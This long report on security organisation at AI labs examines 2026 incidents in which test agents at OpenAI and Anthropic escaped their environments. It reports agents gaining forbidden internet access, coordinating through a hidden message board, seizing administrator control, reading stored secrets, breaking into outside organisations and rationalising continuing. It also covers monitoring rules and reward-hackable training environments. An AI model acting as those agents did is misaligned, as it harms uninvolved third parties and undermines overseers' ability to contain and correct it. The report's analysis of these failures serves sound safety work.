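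If a company blames its security team for break-ins but never for delays, a team with veto power has an incentive to refuse too much. Engineers who expect a refusal will stop asking and go back to workarounds.

OpenAI's newer rule for monitoring alerts avoids some of this by making a pause the default when nobody is sure. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An ordinary veto requires somebody to make the case for stopping, usually with incomplete evidence and an expensive run under way, whereas this rule requires somebody to make the case for continuing. However, the rule covers only what the monitors flag, and a tired engineer may be quick to find an alert false when the alternative is halting a colleague's work.

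Boards can overrule even the chief executive. OpenAI's directors set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, with Altman as a member (Fortune, 2024). That September, the company made the committee independent, without Altman, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a model's release. That authority would have been little use in July 2026, because the model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Authority over security has to cover training and internal testing as well.

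Directors also depend on managers for most of what they know. Aschenbrenner says he lost his job partly because he wrote to directors. If other employees think they will lose theirs for doing the same, the board will learn about weak controls only after those controls fail.

A budget lets the security team act without having to win an argument each time. The team can use it to hire staff and buy tools, but not to get four weeks in someone else's release schedule. Budgets can also disappear. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a safety research team in 2023 and dissolved the team in May 2024. The company's new monitoring is a similar commitment, with an estimated overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Whenever computing power is short, a researcher with a deadline can cite that figure as an argument against the monitoring.

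### Microsoft ties pay to security

Microsoft has tried most of these arrangements at once. It is a software company with far more staff and money than an AI lab, but it too had to decide how much speed to give up for security. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret used to confirm users' identities, to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in spring 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company had given security investment and risk management too low a priority. It advised Microsoft's leaders to consider delaying new cloud features until security had substantially improved.

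The panel described a failure of priorities at least as much as one of knowledge. ProPublica reported something similar in June 2024. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, said he had warned colleagues for years about a weakness that Russian hackers later exploited. He also said a product manager had worried that the company would lose government business if it admitted the weakness. Microsoft said it takes all security issues seriously.

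In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security". The company appointed deputy security chiefs to work with its engineering divisions, had senior executives review progress every week, and reported to its board every quarter. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work, and that security would become part of every employee's performance review.

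The sums at stake were small compared with executives' total pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to cut his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the security failures, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, mostly in shares, so the cut equalled about 7% of it. An executive whose shares rise when products ship on time still has a strong incentive to meet deadlines, though a public pay cut may hurt in other ways.

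In September 2024 Microsoft said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the reforms. By April 2025 it reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on 11 more. It had also moved the system that signs logins to better-protected machines in response to the 2023 theft. These figures are the company's own, and they don't show how many break-ins the work prevented.

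In July 2025 attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, exploited flaws in the company's SharePoint software and broke into hundreds of organisations. A patch that Microsoft had issued earlier that month did not fully fix the flaws. This was a bad result for a company that had put security first for more than a year, but it is weak evidence against the reforms. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them, and the flaws were in older software that customers ran on their own servers, whereas the 2023 theft had exposed weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud.

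Outside pressure also weakened. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, so the panel that had publicly embarrassed Microsoft could not return to check its progress. Microsoft's directors now judge whether executives have earned the security part of their bonuses. If the directors count completed objectives, executives will have a reason to complete the easy ones first. A lab that copied the scheme could tie the bonus to a measure that is harder to game, such as the result of a simulated attempt to steal its model weights.

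## Warnings and responsibilities lost between teams

Leaders who are willing to slow down still need someone to tell them when. The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives gave such a warning, but others at the company seem to have stopped at lower levels. Anthropic had a different problem, in that a contractor had built an environment where it was testing models, and for months neither company noticed that the environment was connected to the internet.

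### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. In these tests and in earlier training, the models worked as agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several occasions when staff saw signs that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
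|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported network scanning, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it |
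| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI staff did not connect the intrusion to their own tests until 20 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible.

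Some information seems to have been lost among incident responders. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Researchers and security staff may also have failed to talk to each other, but OpenAI has not said which team made the observation in May or whom it told.

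OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have thought the alert meant the test was working. Network scanning in an accounts department suggests an intruder, but a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like one. The messages between agents were harder to explain that way, because they weren't part of the test.

On 5 July, responders treated the problem mainly as a compromised service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and told the service's developer the next day. Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' messages but did not change the models. By 8 July, agents were online again and had set up a new message board. OpenAI says that when it resumed the tests, it did not yet understand what the messages and the internet access implied for containing its models.

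The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could", which comes closer to admitting that staff already had enough information to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The company's leaders apparently missed the May observation, but on-call staff investigated the June alert and made a decision about it. Better communication would help more with the first kind of failure than the second.

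Outsiders have not checked much of this account. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events from 26 June to 13 July and concentrates on what the agents did. The May observation falls outside those dates. Most of what the public knows about the staff's response comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

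### OpenAI's plan for a central response

OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response because agents' behaviour may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". For example, when an agent leaves messages for other agents, there is no intruder and no stolen data.

The plan adds a procedure for misbehaving models to the company's incident response plan. The procedure will rank such behaviour by severity and specify which kinds staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also name the teams that must respond and specify who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

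If those rules had existed in the spring, the team that saw the messages in May would have had to report them. The rule on restarts would have required a named person to approve the 7 July restart, but that person might have approved it anyway, since the rule would not have told them what to decide.

A faster response to the alert on 19 July might have protected 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Under the new 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, responders paged at once would have been expected to pause the tests by about 12:33, unless they could show that the alert was false. This comparison assumes that the rule would have covered the alert, but OpenAI designed the rule for software that reads models' written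 reasoning, and this alert came from a conventional security tool.

Responders need tools as well as permission to stop a test. OpenAI is building tools that let them find and halt every run of a particular test across the company, and is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

A central team could become a bottleneck, particularly if hacking tests produce alerts all day. It may also know less about each project than the people running it. A lab could check its plan by having a harmless test agent do something that staff are supposed to escalate, such as leaving a message for another agent. It could then measure how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the test.

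### Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular

Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says the search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, four of the runs attacked the same company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data.

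All of these runs involved environments from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company, therefore, had properly checked this part of the instructions.

Anthropic listed several precautions that might have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner: testing every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the logs during the tests, and having both companies read more of the transcripts and network records afterwards.

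Two checks protect a system much better than one only if the people doing them don't rely on each other. Suppose Anthropic and Irregular would each overlook an open connection one time in ten. If they check independently, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. But if each assumes the other has checked, nobody looks. Meyer and Rowan's "logic of confidence" describes this assumption, though Anthropic's account does not establish that either company reasoned this way.

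Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed the six runs. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample after the tests, but it hasn't published the sample's size. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have been more likely than not to miss them all. Software can scan every transcript, so a lab has little reason to rely on a sample in its most dangerous tests.

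The victims were not a reliable source of warnings either. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found that it had missed a set of runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious. In October it disclosed more activity on outside websites. Two people told The New York Times that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website (quoted in Willison, 2026).

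### What a contractor is responsible for

In its own findings, published in August as *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said it had "unintentionally" made internet access available in a few interactions. A fictional company in one of its hacking exercises also shared its name with a real company's website. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular normally checks for such matches and blamed "human oversight" for missing this one. The company promised better documentation of its test set-ups, better log monitoring and faster sharing of information.

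The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said their models had reached the internet during tests by Irregular and attacked outside networks. Irregular said these disclosures referred to the same underlying issue. If so, one lab might have protected all three by checking the connection and telling Irregular, even if the labs, as competitors, never shared their findings with each other.

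Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular's account gave conflicting reasons for overlooking the website. The account suggested that staff had made a mistake, that the real site was obscure, and that a site can appear after a test has been designed. The remedy depends on which happened. Checking names again before each test would catch a new site, but it would not help much if staff had skipped the check. Woodward also criticised the lack of dates and of named people responsible for the fixes.

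Irregular said it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached. That statement did not cover the companies its customers' models had attacked, which had no contract with Irregular and had never agreed to take part. Neither Irregular's promises to the labs nor the labs' promises to their own customers necessarily made anyone responsible for protecting these companies.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, testers should cut the test environment off from the internet and verify this before every test. They should also tell the model which systems it may attack, monitor it continuously, and end the test if it goes beyond those systems. A lab could also name one person on its own staff and one at the testing organisation to check the connection, and require each to do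 so without relying on the other's result.

A clear agreement about internet access would not prevent every incident. According to OpenAI's account of incidents at outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave models internet access in some of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions online. The institute knew about the connection, so the remaining problem was keeping a model within its permitted targets.

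### Tests that the security work had missed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) states that the company's "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" to the July incidents. The models were running in someone else's environment with an open connection, so they had not broken out of Anthropic's systems. But the post also calls the incidents a failure of operational security, and says that the company's hardening effort that spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all."

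These statements are compatible only if "internal security" excludes tests that Anthropic arranged on other companies' systems. That boundary is defensible for model weights, since nobody stole any and Anthropic says the tests had no access to its sensitive internal systems. It makes less sense for the risk that a model will attack someone else. Anthropic chose the models, removed their usual safeguards and wrote the instructions, so it had taken on part of that risk regardless of who owned the computers.

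Security work usually starts with a list of assets that someone might steal. A test environment full of fictional companies contains little worth stealing, so it can easily end up near the bottom. Anthropic acknowledged that such an environment may look low-risk because nothing in it is real, but concluded that a capable agent is itself a threat. Labs may also need a list of every place where a powerful model can run commands, including contractors' systems.

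In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September, it had concluded that its models had also been reckless in pursuing their tasks and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still thought the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The missing check and the models' bad behaviour both contributed, and fixing either might have prevented some of the harm.

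Anthropic agreed in September to an independent METR investigation that covers all four incidents and includes access to employees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's August risk report. They did not investigate how Anthropic and its contractor had divided the work.

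### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also had trouble with warnings that did reach the right people. Its models learn partly by trial and error in training environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. If a task is impossible or its scoring is faulty, a model may learn to cheat. Software checks the environments for such flaws, and human reviewers decide how to handle any it flags.

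By spring 2026, according to Anthropic, staff were producing training environments faster than the company could review them. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and asked their owners to test and repair them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty set-ups, and reinstated them only after repairs. But it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

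Even good software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab has 1,000 environments, 100 of them flawed (the figures are invented). The software flags 80 of the flawed ones but also 90 of the 900 sound ones, so more than half of its 170 flags are false. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, reviewers face 85 hours of work. If they wrongly dismiss a quarter of the correct flags to save time, 20 flawed environments go back into training, along with the 20 the software missed. A dashboard could still show every flag as resolved.

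Anthropic tested how much such flaws might matter by training a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In hacking simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack outside systems to complete its task, and none of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in them behaved as badly. Training on so many known flaws exaggerates the effect of leaving a few in an ordinary mix of environments. Anthropic suspects that the imperfect review contributed to the July incidents, but its later investigation found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

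Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag and expects reviewers to work more closely with environment owners. Owners can explain why a strange-looking task is sound, which should reduce false alarms. But they also want their environments back in training, so a lab should be cautious about letting them clear their own flags. The lab could ask an independent reviewer to recheck a random sample of dismissals and publish the error rate internally.

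### How the incidents bear on the critics' claim

None of the published accounts describes an engineer evading a security policy. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on whether to stop the test, and Anthropic's reviewers made mistakes in a job they had been given. The agents got around restrictions, but that was a failure to contain software, not a workaround by staff.

The incidents give some support to the claim that people who protect systems don't know enough about the work. OpenAI's response leaders did not understand the agents' messages, and someone who studied agents might have explained them. But the critics say this ignorance leads to unworkable rules, while the rules in these incidents were too weak or did not cover the tests.

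Formal checks played a smaller part than the critics' account suggests. Anthropic's models were falsely told that they were offline, but this was meant to set up an exercise, not to satisfy an auditor. The closest parallel to a misleading pass rate is the spring hardening effort, in which most teams met strict completion criteria but the work did not cover the contractors' tests. That is incomplete scope rather than compliance theatre, because Anthropic has not said that it used the criteria to show that those tests were safe.

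No published account measures whether joint working reduces workarounds either. The incidents can only suggest where it might have improved coordination.

### What closer working might have changed

At OpenAI, the best opportunity was probably between 5 and 7 July. The service had failed, the tests had stopped, and responders were already investigating. Someone from the team that had seen the messages in May could have joined them and asked whether the models would behave the same way after the repair. Answering would have delayed the restart, but the service was already down and the risk was easier to see than in May.

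A joint decision on 27 June might have made less difference. A researcher could have told the on-call staff that messages between agents were not a normal part of the test, or could have reassured them that strange behaviour was expected. The researcher might also have wanted the results by a particular date. To change the outcome, the lab would probably have needed a rule that such behaviour stops a test until somebody explains it, and people who knew enough to apply it.

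OpenAI already monitored many training runs, but more contact between teams would not by itself have extended that monitoring to these tests. The company estimates that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though someone would still have had to take responsibility for the alerts.

Anthropic and Irregular needed a check that the test environment couldn't reach the internet more than they needed a closer relationship. An engineer can try to open a public website from inside the environment in a few minutes, without understanding how a model works. Regular meetings might have prompted somebody to ask who had done this, but they might also have made each company trust the other more, giving both a reason to skip the check.

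## Embedded security staff, champions and rotations

Companies that want security staff and developers to work more closely and learn from each other mostly choose among four arrangements. An embedded security engineer is a security specialist who works inside a development or research team. A security partner stays in the security department and serves several teams. A security champion is a developer or researcher who takes on part-time security duties for their own team. In a rotation, engineers temporarily leave their usual work to do security full time.

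### Who pays, who manages and who learns

Companies run these arrangements in different ways, but the table shows a common version of each.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who manages the person | A typical week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded security engineer | The security department or the host team | The host team's leader day to day, often with the head of security deciding pay and promotion | Joins one team's planning, reviews its designs and builds controls for it |
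| Security partner | The security department | A security manager | Divides the week among several teams, answering questions and reviewing risky changes |
| Security champion | The champion's own team, in lost development time | The team's usual manager | Does ordinary development, plus a few hours of reviewing changes and raising problems |
| Engineer on rotation | The home team, which does without the engineer | A security manager or project leader until the engineer returns | Works full time on security for weeks or months |

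Much of the benefit is supposed to come from what security staff and researchers learn from each other. For example, the alarm for large data transfers went off whenever a lab saved a checkpoint. An embedded engineer would hear about checkpoints in planning meetings and could tell the alarm's author to move it to the edge of the cluster. The researchers would see which of their designs the engineer objected to and might start noticing the same problems themselves. But an engineer who loses touch with the security department can't pass anything back to it.

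A security partner who has solved a problem for one team can offer the solution to another, but learns only what each team thinks to mention. Champions already know their team's work but have to learn about attacks, for instance at a regular meeting with security staff. Engineers on rotation bring knowledge of their own systems to the security team and take knowledge of attacks back to their teams.

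Leading labs advertise for some of these roles. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer*, an undated job listing, describes someone who works "embedded with research teams" on projects of about six months. The engineer tests whether the teams' core work can continue under extreme security controls, documents where it breaks, and keeps a "pain-point registry" for the people who design later systems. This could show security staff how a rule would hinder researchers before the lab imposes it. But the job differs from ordinary embedding because the engineer is there to run an experiment and may leave when it ends.

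OpenAI's job listing *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, also undated, describes a role closer to a partner. The engineer belongs to a central team and works with infrastructure and research engineers to build security into the computing clusters. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates, sets out a strategy in which "every engineer can be a security champion", but it is hosted outside the company's own domain and may not be official. If every engineer is a champion, probably nobody has time set aside for the job. Such listings and guides show what a company wants, which may differ from what its staff do.

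### Researchers who joined development teams

The most detailed evidence about joint working comes from researchers who took jobs in ordinary software companies and observed their colleagues, a method called ethnography. For *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* (2020), Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues placed two doctoral students in one company for a combined 1.5 years. The students wrote code, attended meetings and read old code and tickets. They also attacked the company's software to see how developers and managers would react to the flaws they found.

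Staff sometimes introduced or overlooked vulnerabilities on purpose. Palombo and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of managing the responsibilities of everyone with a stake in the software, and concluded that developers' lack of knowledge did not fully explain it. A 2019 poster from the project, *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company*, lists reasons people gave for leaving bugs alone, including that attackers were unlikely to find a bug that had been there for years and that fixing every security problem would cost too much. The first reason is weaker now that AI agents can search large amounts of complicated code.

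Palombo and colleagues recommended "co-creation", in which security experts work beside developers, identify problems with them and supply tools that fit how the developers work. Their own findings suggest that this has a limit, because an expert on the team can warn developers who underestimate a bug but has little to teach those who already know the danger and have decided that the customer's new feature comes first.

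Several of the same researchers, at the University of South Florida, then studied a development team whose managers had just told it to take security more seriously. For *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021), a doctoral student worked on the team as a software engineer three days a week for eight months. The team included five software engineers and made two security-related products. One of the five had a strong background in security, and the company asked him to push for improvements on top of his normal work. He was more of a champion than an embedded security engineer, since the company employed him as a developer.

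Managers had ordered the new approach about two months before the researcher arrived, but almost nothing visibly changed in the researcher's first three months with the team. The security-minded engineer and one colleague worked through tickets for meeting two published security standards, separately from the team's main plan. People called this "burning cycles". The engineer complained that he and his colleague were putting in a lot of effort "but nothing is being done about it".

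Progress began when he drew up threat models, which described how an attacker might target each product, and showed one to the whole team. He and the researcher had already found that one product used the same pair of cryptographic keys for every customer in a certain set-up. They also found a private key on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. He then borrowed a planning game the team already used. Each engineer gave every security problem a risk score, and anyone whose score differed from the others had to explain it. When one engineer tried to move on by adopting the majority's score, the lead engineer insisted that they either defend their original score or explain the change.

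In these meetings, the developers learned how an attacker might use the exposed key, and the security-minded engineer learned from the lead engineer why it was there. The company had once delivered its product to customers over the network, and staff still used that method to set up test systems. The tests did not need a public server, so the team moved the key to an internal one. Someone who knew only about security might have deleted the key and broken the tests.

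In another case, he warned that the design for a new feature might let an attacker run commands or gain extra privileges. The discussion showed that the design gave the feature more access than it needed, and the team shelved that design to look for a safer one. Other engineers began checking user input for malicious content without being asked, and one urged a neighbouring team to update an old programming framework.

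The team recorded 15 security problems outside the compliance tickets, approved eight for development, and scheduled six. Urgent customer requests then pushed two scheduled security tickets down the list. At one planning meeting, after the team had agreed to include a few security tickets, the lead engineer said, "Okay now let's include some real tickets in here as well."

At management's request, the team also installed a scanner to look for known flaws in third-party code. When the scanner found some and blocked engineers from merging their work, the team disabled it by default and opened a ticket to deal with the flaws separately. The team made this decision openly, but it shows that developers can still switch off a control that blocks their work when they have a security expert on the team.

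Tuladhar and colleagues credit the change to engineers applying security knowledge to their own product. This is plausible because the security-minded engineer had been on the team for more than 1.5 years and had already reported some of the same problems without getting anyone interested, so his presence alone had not been enough. But several things changed at about the same time. He now had an official role, and he and the researcher wrote demonstration attacks that made the dangers easier to see. The researcher therefore helped cause the change the study was measuring. The study also had no comparison team, and it counted tickets and described behaviour without measuring break-ins or workarounds.

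*Co-Creation in Secure Software Development* describes two years of the same kind of fieldwork and also recommends co-creation, but it appears to overlap with these studies, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

### Outside help

A company can also bring in experts for a short time, which costs less than embedding them. In *Can Security Become a Routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) followed a development group of about 15 people before and after such a visit. Security consultants tested the group's product, reported its vulnerabilities and gave a training course. The developers understood security better afterwards, but their routines stayed the same. They fixed the reported vulnerabilities in the phase they already used for stabilising the product, and developed new features as before. Group members admitted that something needed to change, but they also defended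 the existing structure, which prevented that change.

The consultants were asked to challenge the developers and teach them about the product's security, but not to advise them on reorganising their work. Pressure to add features left little attention for security, and the group's way of planning had no place for a goal like "improve security". Türpe and Poller (2017) argue more generally that security requires substantial work beyond bug fixing and quality checks. In Tuladhar's study, the champion added security to the team's plan by giving each problem a score and a ticket. This may explain why the results differed, although the two companies probably differed in many other ways.

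Another set of outside workshops seems to have worked better. For *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues interviewed 15 security professionals from 14 organisations about what had worked for them, and concluded that motivating developers was one of the main ways to improve a team's security. They then designed six hours of workshops, spread over three months, for teams without access to security experts, and tried them in three organisations. Full attendance would take a little over 1% of a team's working time in those months.

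Weir and colleagues interviewed participants before the workshops, immediately afterwards and a year later, a longer follow-up than in most studies of this kind, and reported lasting improvement. But the lead researcher ran the workshops, the evidence came from interviews, and the study had no comparison group because the researchers considered one impractical. Instead, they used each team's starting point and its leaders' existing plans to estimate what would have happened without the workshops. *Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security* (2018), a related case study of one commercial team, reported that the intervention took under two days of a facilitator's time and half a day of the team's.

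These results do not show that a lab can replace its embedded security engineers with six hours of workshops. The participants had little or no security experience, so even simple advice might have helped them, but a lab's engineers may already have received that advice. Workshops could still be useful for research teams that handle nothing very sensitive, so that the embedded security engineers can work with the teams that handle model weights.

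### Too few specialists, too little time

The best figures on how many teams a company could serve with its existing security staff come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of companies' software security practices. In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analysed 322 BSIMM assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. For each assessment, security professionals conducted about 20 interviews and recorded which of 121 activities, such as training or code review, the company carried out.

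Every company in the data had a central software security group, so these firms probably took security more seriously than most. Even so, the median group had six people, while the median company had 800 developers. At least half the companies had no champions.

Suppose a company with those median figures organises its 800 developers into 100 teams of eight. If it embeds each of its six specialists in a team, 94 teams get nobody. If the six work as partners instead, each covers about 17 teams and has less than two and a half hours a week per team, even if they do nothing else. If every team had a champion who spent four hours a week on security, the champions would supply 400 hours a week, as much as ten full-time staff, and take up 1.25% of the developers' time. They would know less about security than the specialists, but every team would have one available.

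Champion programmes can be fragile. When BSIMM assessors returned to companies, they found that many had either created or abandoned a group of champions since the last visit. TechBeacon's *BSIMM12 is here* reports that the 128 companies in the 2021 edition had more than 3,000 security group members and another 6,000 champions. That is an average of about 47 champions per company, but many companies could have none if a few have hundreds.

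The most obvious reason a champion programme fails is lack of time. In the team that Tuladhar and colleagues studied, a newly hired tester with a security background wanted to do security testing, but said he had neither the time nor enough knowledge of the product. A manager who appoints a champion without removing other work has given that person a second job, which they will do only when nothing else is urgent. The remedy is to take the four hours out of the team's plan, so that everyone expects a little less code from the champion. The manager also has to protect those hours in the week before a release, when security advice may matter most.

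Weir and colleagues recommend building up champions because companies with more security staff and champions carried out more of the security group's activities (r = 0.69). That correlation explains about 48% of the variation (the square of r), not 69% as their article states. Some of the link is built into the measure, because creating a group of champions and training them are among the activities counted. Company size may also account for some of it, since companies with more developers carried out more activities too (r = 0.49). The main limitation is that BSIMM counts what companies do without measuring whether doing more led to fewer break-ins or workarounds.

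A companion paper, *Infiltrating Security into Development*, found that security professionals had been policing developers less since about 2015. That fits with a move towards shared responsibility, but it doesn't show that developers took over everything the security professionals stopped doing.

Security specialists remain scarce. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies in Germany for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*. The experts' main difficulties were complexity, low security awareness and unsuitable processes, and a shortage of skilled people made all three worse. *Relationship Status* (Naji, Gutfleisch and Naiakshina, 2025), a study of how developers and security experts work together, also starts from the premise that development teams have limited security expertise.

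A leading lab is in a better position than these companies. Anthropic counted 5.2% of its employees as working on security in 2025. At that rate, a company of 800 people would have about 42 security staff instead of six. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's loose count covered the whole company, and many of those people must run shared systems or respond to incidents. A lab also doesn't need an embedded engineer in every team. It could start with the teams that store weights, run the training clusters or test models' hacking abilities, where one mistake can do the most damage.

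A lab with too few embedded engineers could use the shortage to test whether embedding works. If eight similar research teams want an engineer and the lab has only four, it can choose four teams at random and compare how often the two groups bypass controls over the next six months. Eight teams are too few to detect a small effect, but they would provide a comparison that none of the ethnographic studies had.

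### Can an embedded engineer stay independent?

People who work in a team every day tend to absorb its priorities. An embedded engineer eats lunch with colleagues, sees how much a delay would hurt them and may need their leader's approval to get a bonus, so the thief a strict control might stop is much easier to forget. Kirlappos and colleagues observed something similar among line managers, who shared their staff's goals and went along with workarounds. An embedded engineer who did the same could be worse than none, because the rest of the lab would assume somebody was checking.

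Palombo's findings make this worry more serious. If a team knowingly leaves a vulnerability in its product, an embedded engineer is likely to hear about the decision and may come to accept the team's reasons for it. One safeguard is to let the engineer advise on exceptions while someone outside the team approves them. The approver may know less about the work, but can read the engineer's explanation and ask why the team needs a 90-day extension.

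Dual reporting is a common reply to the objection. The research leader decides what the embedded engineer works on each day, while the head of security decides pay and promotion and hears any dispute that the engineer and research leader cannot settle. This makes it less risky for the engineer to challenge the research leader, but it doesn't give the engineer a veto, and the two bosses may give conflicting instructions. If the head of security rarely sees the engineer's work, the performance review will rest mainly on what the research leader says, so the research leader will in practice be the engineer's only boss.

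Moving embedded engineers to a new team every year could keep them from growing too loyal to one team, but it might also take them away just as they were becoming most useful. After more than 1.5 years, the security-minded engineer in Tuladhar's study still lacked detailed knowledge of how his product operated, and some of the solutions he proposed did not fit it. Longer postings combined with checks by outsiders look like a better compromise.

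Independent testing provides a check on embedded security engineers, as long as the testers report to someone other than the team's leader and did not help design the controls. OpenAI has advertised for a senior engineer on its security team who would continuously attack its agent products and work with the engineers who build them on lasting fixes. A tester in that position can still become friendly with the builders, but has less reason to believe that their controls work. The tests may also show that an embedded engineer has been approving too much.

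Some loyalty to the team is useful in an embedded engineer, because researchers who copy data to an unapproved server are more likely to mention it to a colleague than to a visiting auditor. If the engineer reports every confession to the security department, the confessions will stop. The team and the security department could agree on a short list of things the engineer must always report, such as a stray copy of model weights. For lesser problems, the engineer could have a fixed time to help the team find a workable alternative before telling anyone else.

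### Anthropic's rotation in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic tried a much larger and faster arrangement. Its security team directed a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, and this took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the company's usual access controls and monitoring had not been built for. New computing infrastructure was also going up too quickly for a security team of fixed capacity to keep pace.

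The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers rotated out of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning to work on security and safeguards. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic lists these results:

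- Fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data.
- Computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default.
- Internal services had to verify each other's identity before communicating.
- Staff retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services.
- The isolated environments in which jobs run became tighter.
- The company could see more of what was happening on its machines, so that unexpected behaviour would show up as it happened.

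Several of these jobs require the knowledge that critics say security staff lack. Whoever retires an old shared service has to know which projects still depend on it, and whoever cuts standing access has to judge who needs it every day. Engineers who had built or used the systems could presumably answer such questions faster than a security specialist. But Anthropic has not described who did what, and the 150 were product engineers. It gave no number for the researchers, whose work is the critics' main concern.

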